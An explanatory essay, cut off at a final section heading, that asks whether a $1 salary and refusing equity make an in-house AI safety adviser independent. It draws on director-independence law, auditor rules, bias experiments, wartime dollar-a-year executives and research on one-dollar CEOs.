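# Does Forgoing Pay and Equity Make an In-House AI Safety Adviser Independent?

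## Safety advisers, ethics boards and the one-dollar salary

An in-house AI safety adviser advises an AI company on the risks of its systems, on terms the company controls. The adviser may be an employee, a consultant or an unpaid outsider. The risks range from ordinary product failures to catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Because the company picks its own adviser, others may wonder how frank the advice is. Some advisers respond by taking a token salary, too small for its loss to matter, and refusing shares in the company. They offer these terms as evidence that they have no conflict of interest, meaning a private stake that could bias their judgement of the risks.

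### Why companies choose their own advisers

Much of what a safety adviser needs to see is secret, including unreleased models, internal test results and product plans. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023), a survey of the options open to AI companies, points out that a board outside the company has to rely on public information and whatever the company chooses to share. It also describes the relevant expertise as scarce, so companies recruit advisers from a small pool of people, most of whom already have other commitments.

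Many of these arrangements are also voluntary. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let outside researchers examine some of its safety work from the inside. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, remarked that nobody was forcing it to, although OpenAI linked the programme to commitments it had made under the White House Accord. A company that invites scrutiny can set the terms. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept an external board with real power over them, because such a board would reduce their control.

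Companies do benefit from advice on these terms. An adviser may catch a dangerous flaw in time for the company to fix it before release. Directors, who often work part time and rely on what management tells them, gain another source of information. Respected advisers also improve a company's reputation, and critics call it "ethics washing" when that is the main purpose.

### Who pays, who appoints and whether the advice binds

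Five roles are common, and the usual terms differ a good deal between them.

| Role | Who normally pays | Who appoints | Does the advice bind the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | The company, in salary and often equity | Management | No |
| Individual outside adviser | The company, if anyone | Management | No |
| Ethics board | The company, directly or through a trust | The company at first; sometimes the board itself later | Rarely |
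| Board of directors and its committees | The company | Shareholders, or holders of special voting rights | Yes, when the board itself decides |
| Embedded assessor | The outside organisation that employs the assessor | That organisation, with the company's approval | No |

Employees include the researchers who test models and the executives who run safety teams. Fortune (2025) reported that in December 2025 OpenAI was looking for a "head of preparedness" to reduce harms from its technology, at $555,000 a year plus equity. On a job page for a researcher on cybersecurity risks, OpenAI offers $380,000 to $500,000, also with equity. These employees can have a great deal of influence, but the executives they answer to can overrule them.

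An individual outside adviser usually has a main job elsewhere, often at a university or a nonprofit, and advises the company part-time. The adviser may receive a consulting fee, a grant of shares, or nothing.

An ethics board is a standing group, usually of outsiders, that a company sets up to advise on the ethics of its products. A few companies have staffed similar groups internally, as DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, appears to have done with its Institutional Review Committee. At Axon, which makes Tasers and other police equipment, the directors appointed the first members of the ethics board. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had a separate formation committee choose the first members of its Oversight Board. As of 2023, Meta's was the only ethics board Schuett and colleagues knew of that could make binding decisions, which were about what content stays on those platforms.

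A board of directors has legal authority over the company. It sets priorities, oversees risk and can replace senior executives. Shareholders ordinarily elect the directors, but a company can assign those votes differently. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public, also reports that an entity owned by the co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The trustees also advise on the risks and social effects of AI. Anthropic states that they hold no equity and are paid only for their time and service.

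Boards often hand detailed work to committees, such as the Safety and Security Committee at the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI. A committee has whatever authority the full board gives it. If it can only make recommendations, its role is closer to an adviser's than a director's.

An embedded assessor is a member of an outside organisation who works inside an AI company to evaluate its systems. The role is new, and OpenAI said in a statement carried by NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards for it exist yet. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists the four organisations in the programme it started in November 2026: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but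 OpenAI covers the cost of computing and workspace and must approve the staff Transluce sends.

### Salary, equity and vesting

A salary is a fixed sum that an employer pays at regular intervals for work. It stays the same when the company's value rises, unless somebody renegotiates it. Equity means shares in a company, or rights to shares, so its value rises and falls with the company's. One common form is the stock option, a right to buy a share later at a price that the company fixes in advance. The holder can keep the difference if the share price rises above that fixed price, but the option is worthless if it never does.

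Companies rarely hand over equity all at once. Promised shares or options vest, meaning they become the holder's own, on a schedule that usually requires the holder to stay. Partners at the law firm Orrick (2026) describe the market standard for start-up employees as four years with a one-year "cliff". Nothing vests until the end of the first year, when a quarter does, and the rest follows in equal monthly steps. Outside advisers who receive equity usually vest over two years, often with no cliff. In some cases a sale of the company speeds up an adviser's vesting, because nobody expects the adviser to move to the new owner with the staff.

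Suppose an employee receives 48,000 options. After twelve months 12,000 of them vest, and another 1,000 vest each month from then on. Someone who leaves after two years keeps 24,000 and forfeits the other 24,000. The value of the forfeited options depends on the share price, and at a successful AI company it can be very large. Cameron (2026) reported in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* that when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, its employees held about 1.8 billion options with an average exercise price of $2.91, and the offer price was $83. At those prices, 24,000 options would let their holder buy almost $2 million of shares for about $70,000.

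Equity in an AI company can be worth far more than even a high salary. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, estimated that Anthropic's 5,300 employees held a combined $232 billion in stock, or roughly $44 million each. It would take almost 80 years to earn that much on the $555,000 salary that OpenAI advertised for its head of preparedness. Individual holdings varied widely, since early employees received their equity when the company was worth far less, and at least 400 of them held $100 million or more. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and another 35% after the company reported its 2026 earnings, so the value of more than half of their holdings depended on the share price for longer.

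The gap between salary and equity is also wide at OpenAI, which was still private when Fore (2026) compared the two in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*. That average is for 2025 and covers about 4,000 employees, while salaries for many roles started at a little over $200,000. Private shares are harder to sell than public ones and may end up worth nothing if the start-up fails. Still, an adviser who turns down equity in a leading AI company may give up many times more than one who turns down a salary.

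### Pay as one design choice among several

Pay is one of many decisions involved in setting up an advisory body. Schuett and colleagues sort the decisions for an ethics board into five groups: responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. Compensation is one of six questions they raise about membership, along with how members join, how they leave, how many there are, what qualities they need and how much time they give.

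Their advice on compensation is mostly practical. A board that meets occasionally can manage with members who are unpaid or receive only expenses, but a full-time board needs paid members because it will otherwise struggle to find qualified people. Axon paid each member of its ethics board $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each meeting attended, and travel. With two official meetings a year, that came to about $15,000. Members of Meta's Oversight Board reportedly earned six-figure salaries, and their board could bind the company, while Axon's could not. Two boards are far too few to establish a pattern, and a company decides separately how much to pay its advisers and how much power to give them.

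Independence comes up all over the survey, mostly in connection with things other than members' pay:

- **Structure.** A board that is a separate legal entity feels the company's internal incentives less. Management or the directors can disband an internal one, and its members have less protection if they recommend something unwelcome.
- **Appointment and removal.** A board that fills its own vacancies is harder for the company to steer over time. Removal should take a special majority and a special reason, and a member's decisions on matters of substance should never count as one.
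- **Funding.** A company that pays a board's running costs directly can use the money as leverage. Meta instead put several years of funding in advance into a trust.
- **Information.** A company may withhold or delay what the board needs to know, or bury it in long documents, whether or not it means to.

The survey lists options with reasons for and against each, but it does not measure how much any of them changes the advice a company receives. It is useful here because it shows pay as one of several terms on which an adviser serves.

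### The claim and the argument behind it

In July 2023 Elon Musk's new AI company, xAI, took on Dan Hendrycks as its safety adviser (Peters and Roth, 2023, *Dan Hendrycks appointed to advise Musk's xAI*). Hendrycks, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, told TIME that he held no equity in xAI and took a salary of $1 a year to avoid conflicts of interest. He later advised the data company Scale AI on similar terms, and Fortune (2024) quoted him describing the pay as "$12 a year instead of $1". The question is whether such terms make an adviser independent of the company.

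As TIME reported it, Hendrycks's own explanation went no further than conflicts of interest. Others have used the stronger word. A biography published by SCAI (2025), an AI conference in Singapore, described the xAI role as one he holds "independently with a symbolic $1 salary and no equity". Getting from the terms of a contract to a reason for public trust takes several steps, and the argument is easier to examine with each of them written out:

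1. Pay and equity bias advisers or keep them silent.
2. An adviser who refuses both removes that influence.
3. An adviser free of that influence gives independent advice.
4. Outsiders can therefore trust the advice, or the company that takes it.

Each step has to be judged on different evidence. The closest large body of research on whether money biases or silences people concerns company directors, whose pay and shareholdings are often public. Researchers can compare directors with more money at stake to those with less, and look at what each group does when management's interests diverge from the board's duties.

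Whether refusing pay and equity removes their influence on an adviser depends on the person and the contract. The useful, checkable evidence is the written terms, any promise of later payment, stakes in related companies, and the adviser's other sources of income. The adviser's existing wealth also matters, since a salary that one person would hardly notice may be what another needs to pay rent.

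The test of whether an unpaid adviser is independent is how they act when they disagree with the company. Stock exchanges have rules for which directors count as independent, so researchers can check whether directors who meet them act differently from other directors. In a few cases, outside advisers or directors without equity have also come into open conflict with a technology company. What they did and the consequences they faced are more informative than anything they said when they were appointed.

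Public trust depends partly on what outsiders can see. If an adviser's findings stay confidential, the public has to rely on the adviser's reputation and the company's word, whereas publishing the findings lets readers compare them with what the company did next. Trusting the adviser is also not enough reason to trust the company, because the company can ignore an honest adviser.

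## What an adviser has to be independent of

An adviser can be independent of one party and depend heavily on another. Someone who takes no money from an AI company may still need the chief executive's goodwill to keep the role, and the staff's cooperation to learn anything useful. Outsiders therefore learn little from hearing that an adviser is independent unless they also know of whom, and for whose benefit. Company lawyers have argued for decades about what makes a director independent, because shareholders want directors who will stand up to managers. Their definitions apply fairly well to safety advisers, but the legal tests based on them apply less well because they were designed for directors.

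### Outside, disinterested and independent directors

In *Setting the Record Straight*, law professor Clarke (2006) distinguished three kinds of director that lawyers and researchers often treat as one. All they have in common is that none belongs to the company's senior management.

An outside director is anyone on the board who is not an employee. A partner at a law firm whose biggest client is the company counts as one, although the firm could lose a lot of business if it annoyed the managers. Companies appoint outside directors for their expertise, their contacts and a broader view. Clarke asks why a director who only gives advice needs to be independent. One could ask the same about a safety adviser whose advice only the company will use. Independence matters more when the public also relies on the advice.

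A disinterested director has no personal stake in one decision. Courts in Delaware, the most important US state for company law, apply this idea to deals that involve a conflict of interest. Suppose a company wants to buy a building from one of its directors. Under Delaware law as Clarke described it, the conflict alone does not make the sale voidable if the board knows the relevant facts and a majority of the directors with no stake in the sale approve it. The test applies to one transaction at a time, usually after somebody has sued, so a director who is disinterested in this sale can still have a stake in the next.

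An independent director, in the usual sense, has "no need or inclination to stay in the good graces of management" and can speak out against managers inside and outside the boardroom. The director has to stay independent for as long as they serve, and someone has to judge their independence before any dispute has tested it.

A rule that confuses these kinds of independence can test for the wrong one. One US securities rule lets a committee of "non-employee directors" exempt certain trades by company insiders from a rule against short-term profits. Clarke noticed that the trader or the trader's spouse could meet the definition and sit on the committee. The definition excluded people with jobs or business ties at the company, but not people with a stake in the trade.

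A university professor who is an unpaid adviser to an AI company is an outsider. If the professor also has no investments that depend on the company's success, they are disinterested, meaning they have no financial stake in whether it releases a new model. Whether they are independent depends on how much they need or want the company's approval, for any reason. Hendrycks was describing disinterest when he explained his one-dollar salary at xAI as a way to avoid conflicts of interest. His terms are good evidence of disinterest, at least as far as xAI's money is concerned, and weaker evidence of independence.

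### Independence in fact and in appearance

Investors rely on auditors' opinions of a company's accounts. In 2000, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out two standards for auditor independence in its *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*. The first, independence "in fact", is a state of mind of objectivity and lack of bias. Because nobody can observe a state of mind directly, the second tests appearance. An auditor fails it if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor could not judge impartially.

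An adviser can meet one standard and fail the other. A wealthy adviser might give completely honest advice but still look compromised because of a large shareholding. An adviser who takes no pay might look independent but be badly biased by admiration for the company's founder. The SEC wanted both standards because it sought better audits and investors' confidence in them, and an honest audit does little for confidence if investors distrust the auditor.

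A token salary mainly improves appearances, because a company can publish it and others can check it. But the reasonable investor in the SEC's test knows all the relevant facts, and salary is only one of them. Munter, writing for the SEC's accounting staff, warned against a similar shortcut in *The Critical Importance of the General Standard of Auditor Independence* (2022). Some accounting firms had come to treat the SEC's list of relationships that disqualify an auditor as a checklist, and Munter called compliance with it "necessary but not sufficient".

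Accountants also have a useful list of what can go wrong. The ICAEW's *Code of Ethics* (2026), which the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales publishes for its members, describes five threats to sound judgement:

- Self-interest: a financial or other interest influences the accountant.
- Self-review: the accountant has to evaluate their own earlier work. A safety adviser would face this when judging the results of tests they had helped to design.
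- Advocacy: the accountant promotes the employer's or client's position so far that it compromises their objectivity.
- Familiarity: a long or close relationship makes the accountant too sympathetic.
- Intimidation: pressure deters the accountant from acting objectively. One of the code's examples is an accountant who faces dismissal over a disagreement about how to report financial information.

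Giving up pay and equity removes much of an adviser's financial self-interest. It also makes intimidation less effective, because the adviser has less to lose from dismissal. It does not reduce self-review, advocacy or familiarity.

### The legal tests for directors

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) requires most companies that list shares on it to have a majority of independent directors. Section 303A.02 of its rulebook sets a two-part test for independence. First, the board has to determine that the director has no "material relationship" with the company, considering ties such as consulting, charitable and family relationships. Second, a director automatically fails the test if, for example, they have worked for the company in the last three years, or if they or a close relative received more than $120,000 in direct compensation from it during any twelve months of that period.

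Fees for serving on the board and its committees do not count towards the $120,000, however large. Shares do not count either. According to the NYSE's official commentary, "the concern is independence from management", so owning even a significant amount of stock does not by itself rule a director out.

NYSE rules are more lenient about charitable gifts than business payments, which could matter for the many safety advisers who work at nonprofits. A director who works for a firm that does a lot of business with the company is not independent. If the company gives money to a charity that the director runs, it only has to disclose the gifts if they exceed $1 million or 2% of the charity's revenue in a year, whichever is greater. The board still has to consider whether the relationship is material.

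Congress set a stricter test for audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee a company's accounts and its auditor. Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars committee members from taking any consulting, advisory or other compensatory fee from the company beyond their board and committee fees. The detailed federal regulation, *Listing standards relating to audit committees*, also covers indirect payments, such as a fee to a member's spouse or to a law firm in which the member is a partner.

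Section 301 also excludes any "affiliated person" of the company, which the regulation defines in terms of control. Directors who are not executives and own no more than 10% of the voting shares do not count as affiliated. Owning more than 10% does not automatically disqualify anyone.

A director of a company worth $100 billion might have $300,000 a year in board fees, a $90,000 consulting contract with the company and $20 million of its shares. The board could find this director independent under the NYSE test if it considered the consulting work immaterial. To join the audit committee, the director would have to give up the consulting contract but could keep the board fees and all the shares.

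Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), an accounting firm is not independent if it has any direct investment in the company it audits, such as stocks or options. The company pays the auditor's fee, but the rule on audit committees makes its audit committee directly responsible for the auditor's compensation.

### Why directors may keep their fees and shares

These tests are meant to protect shareholders. Hill and Nili (2024), in *Independence Reconceived*, describe independent directors as originally "guardians of shareholder interests" who would help the board check managers' power. Managers can harm shareholders by overpaying themselves, for instance, or by buying other businesses mainly to run a bigger company. A director who owns shares loses money when that happens, which is the main argument for paying directors partly in shares. Board fees are hard to avoid if companies want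 qualified directors. A consulting contract is more worrying because managers may be able to offer it as a favour and later take it away.

The same reasoning explains why the NYSE does not require a majority of independent directors when one person or group holds more than half the votes for directors. Clarke explains that a shareholder with that much power can already replace the managers and does not need the exchange's protection from them. The exemption does not protect members of the public worried about what the controlling shareholder will do.

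A safety adviser's job is to protect the public from the company, and sometimes from the shareholders' interests too. As a hypothetical example, suppose that releasing a model now, instead of after six more months of testing, would earn a company an extra $1 billion but cause an expected $5 billion of harm to other people. The company would have to pay those people $200 million in damages. Early release would leave the shareholders $800 million better off and everyone else $4.8 billion worse off. A director with 0.1% of the shares would gain $800,000, and could vote for early release while meeting every test of independence from management.

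Managers and shareholders may well agree in a case like this, so a director who is independent only of managers provides little protection. Clarke concludes that a director serving the public interest should arguably be independent of everyone with an interest in the company and follow only their own conscience. He doubts that this would work well. It is hard to see who could hold the director to account, and in practice a director without security of tenure tends to answer to whoever appointed them. An adviser who claims to speak for the public faces both problems.

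Another of Clarke's criticisms is that the NYSE rules try to remove one motive, the wish to please management, without making sure that directors have any other. If regulators also cut a director's ties to the company's fortunes, the director may have no consistent reason to do anything. Refusing pay and equity likewise removes a reason to keep quiet without giving the adviser a reason to speak up. That reason has to come from elsewhere, such as personal conviction or a professional reputation for candour.

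### Free judgement and the power to act on it

A person with no ties to a company may still lack an independent view of it. In *Director Independence Reconceived* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), Hill and Nili argue that the law has concentrated on adding to the list of disqualifying ties and has neglected directors' perspectives. They want directors to ask what a manager might have missed in a plan, as well as what the manager might personally gain from it. An AI safety adviser could have no financial interest in a company and still share all its assumptions about which risks are realistic.

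An adviser who thinks freely and critically may still have no power. Audit committees have both independence and authority. Under the eCFR rule, they are directly responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the company's auditor. They can also hire their own lawyers and other advisers, and the company must provide the funding they consider appropriate for this.

The NYSE rules on executive pay treat advisers differently from directors. Before a board's compensation committee chooses a consultant, it has to consider six factors that bear on the consultant's independence from management, including the fees the consultant's firm receives from the company, personal relationships with executives and any shares the consultant owns. Share ownership is explicitly a reason for caution, unlike in the test for directors. But the committee may still hire a consultant who is not independent, and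 it does not have to follow anyone's advice. Most safety advisers are in a similar position, except that no stock exchange requires an AI company to consider their independence before appointing them.

### The cost of dissent

How much an adviser has to lose by disagreeing with the company can be written as an expected loss, meaning the probability of a loss multiplied by its size:

**Cost of dissent = p × (pay + unvested equity + value of access and influence + value of relationships and future work)**

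Here *p* is the probability that the adviser loses the role for giving unwelcome advice. Pay means the income the adviser would lose before finding comparable work. Equity includes only unvested equity, since the adviser would keep the rest. Access and influence include seeing unreleased models and having the chief executive's attention. The last item covers friendships, introductions and later jobs, at this company or at others whose leaders might hear about the dispute.

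In an illustrative example, an adviser who dissents might have a 30% chance of losing the role, and with it $300,000 in pay and $2 million in unvested equity. If the other items are worth $500,000 to the adviser, the total at stake is $2.8 million and the cost of dissent is 0.3 × $2.8 million, or $840,000. Without pay and equity, only the $500,000 is at stake and the cost falls to $150,000. The table compares this with an adviser who values the other items at $3 million.

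| Terms | Other items worth $500,000 | Other items worth $3 million |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser accepts pay and equity | $840,000 | $1,590,000 |
| Adviser refuses both | $150,000 | $900,000 |

Refusing pay and equity lowers the cost by $690,000 in both columns, which is an 82% reduction for the first adviser but only 43% for the second. The second adviser has more to lose without pay or equity than the first has with both.

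Some people take these roles because they hope to prevent a catastrophe. They might give up millions of dollars in pay for the chance to influence a leading AI company, and they would be correspondingly reluctant to lose that influence. Such an adviser may let a smaller problem pass in order to still be there for a bigger one. This can be sensible, but outsiders would have no way to tell it apart from timidity.

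When the unvested equity is worth far more than $2 million, refusing it removes most of what the adviser could lose by dissenting, unless the adviser values the other items just as highly.

The probability of dismissal matters as much as the amounts, because it multiplies all of them. If strong protection against dismissal reduced *p* from 0.3 to 0.05, the first adviser could accept the full $300,000 and $2 million and still have an expected loss of $140,000, slightly less than the $150,000 for the same adviser working unpaid and unprotected.

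Nobody can measure most of these quantities precisely, and some could change sign. For example, an adviser who loses a role after a principled objection might gain a reputation that leads to better work elsewhere. The formula is more useful for comparing arrangements than for valuing any one of them.

It also assumes that the adviser has noticed a danger and is deciding whether to mention it. Bias can prevent the adviser from noticing the danger at all. The ICAEW code warns that unconscious as well as conscious bias affects professional judgement. Its examples include groupthink and confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence for what one already believes. An adviser who has spent two years among a company's engineers may sincerely conclude that a dangerous model is safe. The formula would not reveal this, since an adviser who sees no problem has no dissent to be penalized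 for.

The formula also leaves out whether anyone heeds the advice, which a company can ignore however little the adviser has to lose.

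## What working for a token salary changes

A token salary gives an adviser who has already noticed a danger less to lose by dissenting. It may or may not also make the adviser's judgement less biased. Several experiments have studied how people judge a company when they are working for one side.

### How a client changes an honest opinion

Auditors, like safety advisers, are supposed to judge a company impartially while working for it. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors at a Big Four firm five problems that accounting standards did not clearly settle. Half the auditors read that the company in each problem had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor considering putting money into the company. Auditors assigned to the company approved its accounts 29% of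 the time, compared with 21% for those assigned to the investor.

Eight percentage points is a modest difference, a little over a third of a standard deviation. But the clients were fictional, and nobody's income depended on the answers. The auditors also had reasons to be strict. They had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice, and they had just signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". When they calculated their own figures, the two groups differed in the same direction, but the difference was not statistically significant.

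The second experiment tested whether money causes this kind of bias. Moore and colleagues put 112 paid volunteers into groups of four: the buyer of a company, the seller, and an agent for each. The agents first advised their clients on what the company was worth. They then wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would see, and earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of an expert panel's figure, so at this stage they gained nothing by favouring their clients. The panel, eight professors of accounting and finance, had valued the company at $14 million.

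Agents received one of three kinds of pay for the task as a whole:

- **Fixed fee:** $9, whatever they advised and whatever the sale price.
- **Performance pay:** $3, plus 50 cents for each $1 million that the price moved in the client's favour from a set starting point.
- **Future business:** $3, plus up to $10 that the client could choose to award afterwards.

In private, the sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The gap of $7.8 million is more than half of what the professors thought the company was worth. How the agents were paid made no significant difference to the gap. Agents on the fixed fee were biased too, although they had no financial reason to want a high or low price.

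The agents realized that their role had affected them but badly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, when their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) had earlier proposed a theory of "moral seduction" to explain why professionals often fail to see how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. If that is right, an adviser's sincere belief in their own objectivity is poor evidence that they are objective.

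### Whether no pay means no bias

The agents on the fixed fee are evidence that bias does not come only from money, so an adviser may not get rid of it by refusing money. The third experiment by Moore and colleagues adds more evidence. They paid every agent $9 and varied how well the agents knew their clients. Some never met their clients, some sat beside them and exchanged paperwork, and some spent a few minutes chatting with them about their home towns and hobbies. Sellers' agents again gave higher private valuations than buyers' agents, $16.5 million against $11.3 million. Chatting made no significant difference. Agents who never met their clients favoured them by $1.4 million, compared with $3.5 million for the rest, but this gap could have arisen by chance.

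Agents also had little idea when they were right. In this experiment, 57% bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors', but only 25% of the valuations were that close.

These findings don't show that pay is harmless. The second experiment split 56 agents among six combinations of role and pay, about nine in each, so it could probably have detected only a large effect. The sums were also tiny, and a possible $10 bonus is a poor guide to how a salary of several hundred thousand dollars affects someone with a mortgage.

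Pay did affect what agents told their clients. Half of those on the fixed fee endorsed the client's valuation without changes, compared with only 17% of those hoping for future business. About 56% of the agents hoping for future business urged a more extreme valuation, twice the 28% among agents on the fixed fee. These groups were small as well, but the result fits a common worry that consultants may tell clients what will get them hired again. A token salary with no prospect of later work removes that temptation.

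The agents' job was also more partisan than a safety adviser's ought to be. An adviser who only reviews a company's safety tests is more like the auditors, for whom the effect was smaller. But many advisers do other work too, and might defend the company's safety plan to legislators one week and review it the next. Moore and colleagues suspect that nobody can do both kinds of work well, because the arguments a person has made for one side come to mind more easily afterwards. An adviser whose pay was cut to a dollar would still be doing both.

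Working for nothing could make this worse. Moore and colleagues suggest that people who take a side for money can tell themselves they did it for the money, while people without such a reason may resolve their discomfort by deciding that they agree with the side they took. They offered this as a possible explanation for why pay had so little effect on private valuations, but did not test it directly. If it is correct, an unpaid adviser who speaks up for a company may end up believing in the company more than a paid one would.

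Small favours can matter too. *All Gifts Large and Small* (2003) criticizes guidelines that barred doctors from accepting large gifts from drug companies but allowed pens, notepads and coffee, citing considerable evidence that gifts of negligible value can influence people, sometimes without their realizing it. An adviser who turns down a salary may still accept travel, dinners and early access to new models. Whether these have the same effect on safety advisers is untested, but a rule based only on the amount of money would not cover them.

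### Dollar-a-year men in wartime government

During the Second World War, the American government recruited business executives to help run military production and paid them a token salary of a dollar a year. According to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Special Committee to Investigate the National Defense Program*, these "dollar-a-year men" kept drawing salaries from some of the country's largest corporations. Harry Truman, then a senator, led the committee that investigated them.

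An early Truman Committee report, quoted at length in Glotzer's *The Truman and Vinson Reports* (1942), covered the Office of Production Management, one of the agencies where executives worked for a token salary. Important procurement contracts needed their approval and so had to fit their ideas about business. They tended to believe that only companies as big as their own could do the work, and that the war left no time to consider smaller ones. They were also reluctant to make producers of strategic materials expand, because spare capacity might hurt profits after the war.

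The committee wrote that the executives "subconsciously reflect the opinions and conclusions" they had reached as managers of large companies, which can happen without dishonesty. Moore and colleagues later found something similar in their experiments, where people carried the outlook of one role into another that required impartiality.

The committee wanted the government to pay the executives properly and the executives to cut their financial ties to their companies. This would have removed one reason to favour an employer, even if the executives kept their opinions. Glotzer, whose Trotskyist journal opposed big business, thought it would achieve nothing, because the committee itself had traced the executives' views to their careers. That goes too far, but it is fair to say that changing who pays people does not quickly change how they think.

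Donald Nelson, who took charge of war production in 1942, kept the dollar-a-year men. Time reported that he considered their talents essential. According to Glotzer, Nelson did not think the government could get such people if they had to give up their private incomes for salaries of about $10,000.

Time's *The Pain and the Necessity* reported that Robert Guthrie resigned from the War Production Board, Nelson's new agency, complaining that dollar-a-year men were holding back the war effort. His charges concerned the Board's programme for converting industry, particularly makers of durable consumer goods, to war work. A U.S. Senate (1942) committee report took up these charges and suggested that the dollar-a-year men's loyalties had delayed production.

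Executives who worked for the government for a dollar had their judgement doubted because somebody else, with a strong interest in their decisions, was paying them thousands. With an AI safety adviser, the AI company pays the dollar instead, and outsiders need to know who pays the rest. A university salary would usually cause little concern, but income from an investor in the company would cause a lot. So would income from a competitor, which might want the adviser to be too harsh.

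The comparison is imperfect, because the executives had power over contracts that could enrich their employers, whereas most safety advisers can only make recommendations.

### One-dollar chief executives

Some chief executives also take a salary of $1. Loureiro, Makhija and Zhang (2011), in *Why Do Some CEOs Work for a One-Dollar Salary?*, searched a large database of executive pay for anyone with a salary of $1 or less in any year from 1992 to 2005. They found 100 chief executives, excluded 24 who had served for less than a year, and read company filings on the other 76.

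In 26 of those 76 cases, about a third, the salary figure was misleading. Twenty-one of the executives drew a salary from another source, four took consulting fees instead, and one had received the salary in advance. For example, United Stationers paid its chief executive, Thomas Sturgess, nothing in 1995, but he received compensation from another firm, Wingate Partners.

The executives in the 50 genuine cases also sacrificed less than they appeared to. About 78% of them received shares or options, often explicitly in place of the lost salary. At the median, they gave up about $610,000 in salary, while their option awards were worth $2 million more than those at similar companies, though the difference in median awards was not statistically significant. Once Loureiro and colleagues allowed for company size, risk and performance, total pay was about the same as other chief executives'. A later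 version of the research, *One dollar CEOs* (Loureiro, Makhija and Zhang, 2019), reported that it was higher.

They considered several reasons why a chief executive might accept such terms. Capable executives may be betting on themselves, which would show investors that the company has good prospects. Powerful executives may be using the gesture to distract people from their other benefits. Carl Yankowski, who ran the handheld-computer company Palm, called a $1 salary "good personal marketing that's worth a fortune in publicity".

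Loureiro and colleagues favoured the less flattering explanation. Over the next three years, shares in the one-dollar companies underperformed those of a comparison group by nearly 1% a month. The companies also seemed less able to stand up to their chief executives, who owned 10% of the shares on average, compared with 3% in the comparison group. Only 34% of the one-dollar companies had a fully independent pay committee for executives, compared with 67% of the comparison group. In *A $1 CEO isn’t a bargain*, Kimes (2011) described the salary as a possible "smokescreen".

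*Making Sense of One Dollar CEO Salaries*, which examined 93 chief executives between 1993 and 2011, reached a kinder conclusion. Its evidence is consistent with some chief executives making a sacrifice while their companies were in crisis, and others leading growing companies and signalling better performance to come. Poor returns do not prove bad motives, since an executive who makes a real sacrifice to save a failing company may still fail. However, Loureiro and colleagues found that weak past performance did not predict who took a $1 salary, so attempts to rescue failing companies are a less likely explanation for their results. Given the small samples and varied circumstances, a $1 salary is probably sincere in some cases and a distraction in others.

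Safety advisers who also refuse equity cannot make up their lost salary the way most of these executives did, so it would be unfair to count the findings about options against them. The 26 misleading cases are more relevant, because an adviser with no equity could still be living on consulting fees or a salary from an interested party.

### What a company loses by not paying

Even small payments can affect how much work people do. Adams and Ferreira (2008), in *Do directors perform for pay?*, studied directors of listed American companies from 1996 to 2003, when many companies paid a fee for each board meeting a director attended. Directors were less likely to have attendance problems where the fees were higher, even though the average fee was only about $1,000, a small fraction of a typical director's wealth.

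*Regulatory Pressure and Bank Directors' Incentives to Attend Board Meetings* (Adams and Ferreira, 2008) reports a similar pattern in banking. Bank directors appeared to have worse attendance records than directors of non-financial companies, even though regulators strongly urge them to attend. Their attendance was related to their incentives, including meeting fees, which averaged $1,179 in 2002 dollars. Poor attendance did not make a director more likely to leave the board. A modest fee may therefore have encouraged attendance when neither regulatory pressure nor the risk of losing the seat did.

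These studies are observational, so something else about the companies with higher fees may explain part of the difference. They also measure attendance, and a director can attend every meeting without asking a hard question. A larger annual salary might not have the same effect as meeting fees, because a director would receive it whether or not they turned up. Most companies now prefer annual payments. A survey described in Pearl Meyer's *Boards Strike Meeting Fees Amid Rising Workloads* found that only 10% of 1,400 companies still paid board meeting fees. Axon's $5,000 for each ethics board meeting was closer to the older practice, while a salary of $1 a year gives an adviser no financial reason to attend meetings.

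Strong conviction might be reason enough to advise without pay, but unpaid advisers usually need another job, which limits their time. An adviser who can spare five hours a week for 48 weeks works 240 hours a year, compared with about 1,900 for a full-time employee. If the company tests a new model every two months, the adviser has 40 hours for each one, including meetings and reading. The company's own staff will have spent far longer on it, so the adviser will have to trust much of what they report. Such an adviser may be less independent in practice than a paid one with time to check the results.

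A token salary also limits who can take the role. Of the one-dollar chief executives that Loureiro and colleagues studied, 30% were on the *Forbes* list of the 400 richest Americans, against under 5% of the comparison group. Nelson believed he could get the executives he wanted only if their companies kept paying them. An AI company that offers $1 a year for a demanding role will mostly attract people who are already rich or whose employers support them, and will lose capable candidates who have neither advantage, such as a young researcher with student debt.

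People who can take the job for a token salary may have conflicts of their own. Someone rich enough to work for nothing may have made their money in technology and still have investments there. Someone with an outside employer has to consider what that employer wants. If the company instead guaranteed a salary for several years, it would avoid many of these conflicts and still be unable to threaten to stop the adviser's pay.

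### Token pay as a signal
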